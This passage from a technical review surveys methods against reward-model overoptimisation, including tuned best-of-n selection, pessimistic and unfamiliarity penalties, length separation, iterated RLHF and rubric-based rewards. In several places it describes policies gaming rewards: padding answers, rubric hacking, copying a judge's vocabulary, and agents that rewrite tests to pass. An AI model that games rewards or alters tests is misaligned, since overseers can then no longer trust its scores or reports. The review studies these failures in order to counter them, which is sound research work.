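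Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, samples that many answers, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the developer first converts the scores to ranks, this method closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. At the same average score, the two differ in KL divergence by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths by changing $\mu$, without training a new policy for each.

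Both methods leave the developer to choose $\lambda$, $\mu$ or $n$. The team's HedgeTune algorithm does this with a sample of answers that have both reward-model scores and measurements of true quality. For best-of-$n$, it uses the average quality $Q(u)$ of the answers that score higher than a share $u$ of the others. The winner's expected quality is the integral of $Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}$, so the best $n$ is where the slope of that integral with respect to $n$ is zero:

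$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, u^{n-1} (1 + n \ln u)\, du = 0$$

Suppose $Q(u) = u - u^{100}$. Quality then rises with the score for about the lowest 95% of answers and drops to zero at the very top. The expected quality of best-of-$n$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$$

| Answers sampled, $n$ | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The peak is at exactly $n = 10$, and by $n = 100$ selection is no better than picking an answer at random.

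Quality can have more than one turning point as $n$ changes, so Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that it has at most one is too broad. Suppose an answer has quality 1 if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. Expected quality is 0.40 with one sample, rises to 0.61 with 3, falls to 0.07 with 30 and rises again to 0.95 with 3,000. A search for the peak that stops where the slope is zero could therefore settle on the wrong value of $n$. Plotting the whole curve avoids this problem and needs no extra data.

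One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-$n$. The team also trained 44-million-parameter reward models and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With the right $\lambda$, soft selection reached the peak gold score and did not then decline. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting ignored its scores.

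Tuning like this makes the best use of a flawed ranking but doesn't correct its errors. It also picks the setting that does best on average over the calibration prompts, and that setting could still be too aggressive for a particular kind of question.

### Pessimism about poorly covered answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, find that how well any selection rule could do depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already produces the best answers. To measure coverage, they divide the ideal policy's probability of giving each answer by the reference policy's, then average this ratio over the ideal policy's answers. A large average, $C$, means poor coverage. For example, if the ideal policy always gives one particular answer and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, $C = 100$.

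Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, whatever the selection rule, there are cases in which the selected answers fall short of the ideal by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the reward model's error falls on 1% of the answers, the error there can be as large as 1 while the overall error stays at 0.1, so the reward model may be completely wrong about the one answer that matters. Sampling more answers can't fix this, because the bound applies however much computing the developer uses.

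Best-of-$n$ can get close to this limit only when coverage is good in a stricter sense and the developer picks the right $n$. Huang and colleagues propose a rule with a broader guarantee, which applies the chi-squared penalty at the moment of selection. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to

$$\max(r - c,\, 0)$$

where $c$ is a cutoff. The algorithm draws answers and accepts or rejects them at random so that the accepted ones follow this rule approximately. With $c = 0$, an answer that scores 10 gets 5 times the boost of an answer that scores 2. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, it would get about 3,000 times the boost. A single badly overrated answer therefore has much less influence.

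The pessimistic rule guarantees that, with a suitable penalty weight, extra samples stop doing harm beyond a certain point. In a test on school maths problems, best-of-$n$ became less accurate as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic rule did not. The developer still has to choose the weight, and a good choice depends on how large the reward model's errors are.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the chi-squared rule is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike, including some that are better. Its alternative estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

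$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

and the highest adjusted score wins. Training the small network requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels.

The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning questions, using up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on answers to questions from the first set, GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

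| Questions | Score alone, at its best $n$ | Score alone, $n = 512$ | Score with penalty, $n = 512$ | Penalty alone, $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At $n = 512$, adding the penalty improved accuracy on all three sets. But on the two sets that the small network hadn't seen, using the score alone with the best $n$ would have given higher accuracy than using the penalty at $n = 512$. Finding the best $n$ would have required some correct answers to check against.

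Surprisingly, ignoring the reward model's score and returning the most familiar-looking answer (last column) did better than the combination on two of the three sets. The gains on those two sets came from relying less on the reward model rather than from using its scores better. Typical answers may be a safe choice for reasoning questions, but the best poem or explanation may be unusual. The method also can't catch a flaw that is common in ordinary answers, such as padding, because the small network will score it as familiar.

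### Adjusting caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of caution to each prompt. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates how concentrated the answers are near the maximum score. It models the share of answers within a distance $x$ of the maximum as $x^{1/\kappa}$. For $x = 0.01$, that is 0.01% of the answers if $\kappa = 0.5$, 1% if $\kappa = 1$, and 10% if $\kappa = 2$. The paper calls a large $\kappa$ a heavy tail, but this is not the same as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

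When $\kappa$ is small, Hsu and colleagues' method behaves like soft best-of-$n$, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. When $\kappa$ is large, it moves towards the linear weights of the pessimistic rule. They report that it did better than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, across a range of policies and reward models.

Best-of-Tails adjusts how cautious it is without quality labels, but it relies on the pattern of scores to indicate where the reward model is unreliable. That won't always work, because a cluster of scores near the top could mean that many answers are excellent or that many exploit the same flaw in the reward model. In Gui and colleagues' audit, the spread of the top scores alone was a poor guide to where a smaller $n$ would help. The audit used a different measure of spread, so its result raises doubt about Best-of-Tails but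 doesn't test it directly.

| Selection method | What the developer needs to know about true quality |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-$n$ or Best-of-Poisson | Nothing to run it, but some measurements to choose the settings |
| HedgeTune | Quality measurements for a sample of answers, once for each policy and reward model |
| Chi-squared pessimism | Roughly how large the reward model's errors are |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Nothing to train the small network, but some measurements to choose $\lambda$ |
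| Best-of-Tails | No labels for individual prompts, but the pattern of scores must reveal the risk |

For HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the measurements from a language-model judge or a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. The calibration will then include any errors that the judge shares with the everyday scorer.

### Separating length from quality

If developers know which trait a reward model overrates, they can try to remove its effect from the score. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, on the usual human preferences. Extra terms in the training loss push the part of the preference that depends on length into the length output and the rest into the quality output. The developer discards the length output before reinforcement learning and optimises only the quality output. The reward model learns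 from the data how much of the preference to attribute to length, rather than subtracting a fixed penalty for each word.

The separation can also remove useful information. Suppose length and true quality have a correlation of 0.5, because longer answers often contain more facts. A score uncorrelated with length can then have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$ with quality, even if it is otherwise perfect. Whether the separation is worth this loss depends on how badly the original reward model overrated padding.

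A length correction can also backfire if a newer reward model already penalises padding, or if the policy becomes overconfident instead. Extra training pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues can counter other traits, but someone must first identify each trait.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Developers can ask people to judge the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on those judgements, so they don't have to guess which flaws the policy will exploit. If the policy starts padding its answers, raters can mark the padding down. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated rounds of retraining would help.

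A policy that moves a distance $d$ from its starting point in a single round gains $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ in gold score. If the developer splits the distance into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model between them, each round gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

Using $k$ rounds instead of one therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d \approx 2.7$, a single round gains 1.36. Four rounds over the same total distance gain 3.24, which is 1.88 more.

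The formula also implies that the highest possible gain with $k$ rounds is $k$ times larger, since each round could reach its own peak, but the gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to the total distance, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. They also note that new labels don't change the $\alpha$ term, which includes the winner's curse.

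In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. They compared several ways of using the data and the earlier policies.

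After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, provided the team restarted the policy from its original version in each round. Training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest data also helped considerably, even with no more data than in the first round, which suggests that fresh answers have some value beyond adding data.

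Continuing from the latest policy was much less reliable. In one such version, the policy overoptimised early and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Even the best versions gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit grows with $\ln k$. Wolf and colleagues didn't fit Gao's formula, and their best method restarted the policy each round, while Gao's calculation assumes that each round continues from the last. The versions that continued ran each round for thousands of steps with only a weak KL penalty, instead of dividing a fixed distance into shorter parts. The diminishing gains loosely fit the formula, because $\ln k$ rises by 0.69 from one round to two but only 0.29 from three to four. The failure to recover shows that gains from successive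 rounds don't simply add up if one round goes too far.

Repeated collection may also be less reliable with human raters than with gold labels. If raters accept confident errors, more rounds will train the reward model to reward those errors more consistently.

### Rubrics

When a language model grades answers against a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of the rubric's requirements that an answer meets. This shows why an answer received its score and reduces the reward model's reliance on traits that merely accompanied good answers in its training data. It also lets developers reward an important fact that most raters would overlook.

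A policy can meet a rubric's requirements without giving a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts and compared how often answers met them before and after training.

| Kind of requirement | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer should contain something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
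| The answer should avoid errors or other faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Training mainly improved what the rubrics rewarded most. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, of which nine reward particular facts and one rewards avoiding dangerous advice. A safe answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while an answer with eight facts and one dangerous recommendation scores 8. Giving the safety item more weight would help here, but only because whoever wrote the rubric thought to include it. In the same paper, judges who assessed the answers without the rubric also found that quality fell.

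The language model that applies the rubric can also introduce errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The reward rose while scores from a separate panel of judges fell. Some of the reward was "vacuous credit", which the judge gave for information or advice that the answer didn't contain. If a judge awards 3 of the 5 points for advising a patient to call an ambulance, and the answer never mentions one, those 3 points are vacuous. Subtracting them would correct the reward, but this requires a second judge that can reliably detect the omission.

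Researchers have begun to test remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. The two approaches could be combined.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) reduces the rubric score's influence on training when a separate assessment suggests the score is unreliable. Compared with ordinary training, an independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317, while the rubric score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549. The gap between the two scores shrank by about a fifth.

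*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy in ranking the best answers matters most in a reward. On this view, a rubric that only separates bad answers from acceptable ones will stop being useful once the policy is reasonably good. The rubric then needs requirements that distinguish excellent answers from good ones, and these take more expertise to write.

### Judges that reason and automatic checks

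Judge models that write out their reasoning can weigh several considerations and assess unfamiliar answers in more detail than a reward model that outputs only a score. But Lai and colleagues' R-Align experiments showed that these judges can make the right choice for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also points out that replacing human raters with an AI judge replaces the raters' blind spots with the judge's.

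Wahi describes a defect-finding system in which an automatic process exploited an AI judge just by revising the instructions given to a language model. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision with which the system identified defects didn't change. A KL penalty during training couldn't have prevented this, because no one had retrained the model. Limiting changes to the instructions wouldn't reliably prevent it either, because a short instruction can alter behaviour a great deal. Measuring precision separately did reveal the problem.

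Automatic checks avoid many of these errors. A program that compares a final number with the correct one isn't affected by length, flattery or confident wording, and it can test millions of answers consistently. But it checks only what the developer specified. A sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning get the same reward if both end in the right number. Software agents can sometimes pass the tests by rewriting them.

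### What the methods cost

The reported gains don't show which method is best. Coste and colleagues measured gold scores after 12,500 samples, Eisenstein and colleagues measured win rates, and the study of unfamiliar answers measured accuracy on reasoning questions. The studies also used different policies, reward models and amounts of optimisation. The resources each method requires are easier to compare.

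| Method | Main extra cost |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Training several reward models and scoring every answer with each |
| Tuned or pessimistic selection | Generating many answers to each question, plus some quality measurements |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Training a small network and running it on every answer |
| Separating length from quality | A more complicated loss, but almost nothing extra when scoring |
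| Repeated data collection | New labels, a new reward model and more policy training in every round |
| Rubrics | Writing requirements and checking each answer against them |
| Automatic checks | Writing reliable tests, where the task allows them |

The compute and memory an ensemble needs depend on the size of its members. In Coste and colleagues' tests, five reward models with 44 million parameters each had 220 million in total, about a sixth as many as the policy, so scoring answers took little compute compared with generating them. If each reward model were as large as the policy, the ensemble would be five times the policy's size, and keeping all five models in memory could be a serious burden. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

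Eisenstein and colleagues built more varied ensembles by pretraining each language model from scratch, which costs much more than fine-tuning copies of one model. A company that trains an assistant may already have several suitable language models, but most other developers will have to fine-tune copies of one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of such copies still improved results with larger reward models or more data.

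Best-of-$n$ and its variants require extra computation for every question users ask. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 42 minutes per prompt. Practical systems use far fewer samples. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation for training, but only once, and the trained policy then writes just one answer per question.

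When data is collected repeatedly, the labels are often the main expense, and each new reward model takes longer to train if the data is pooled. Rubrics reduce the need for human comparisons but add work for the judge. The 500 prompts in the rubric study had about 26 requirements each, so scoring 16 answers to one prompt takes more than 400 separate decisions. Writing a new rubric for every answer during training would take even more work, and *Chasing the Tail* calls it too inefficient for large-scale use.
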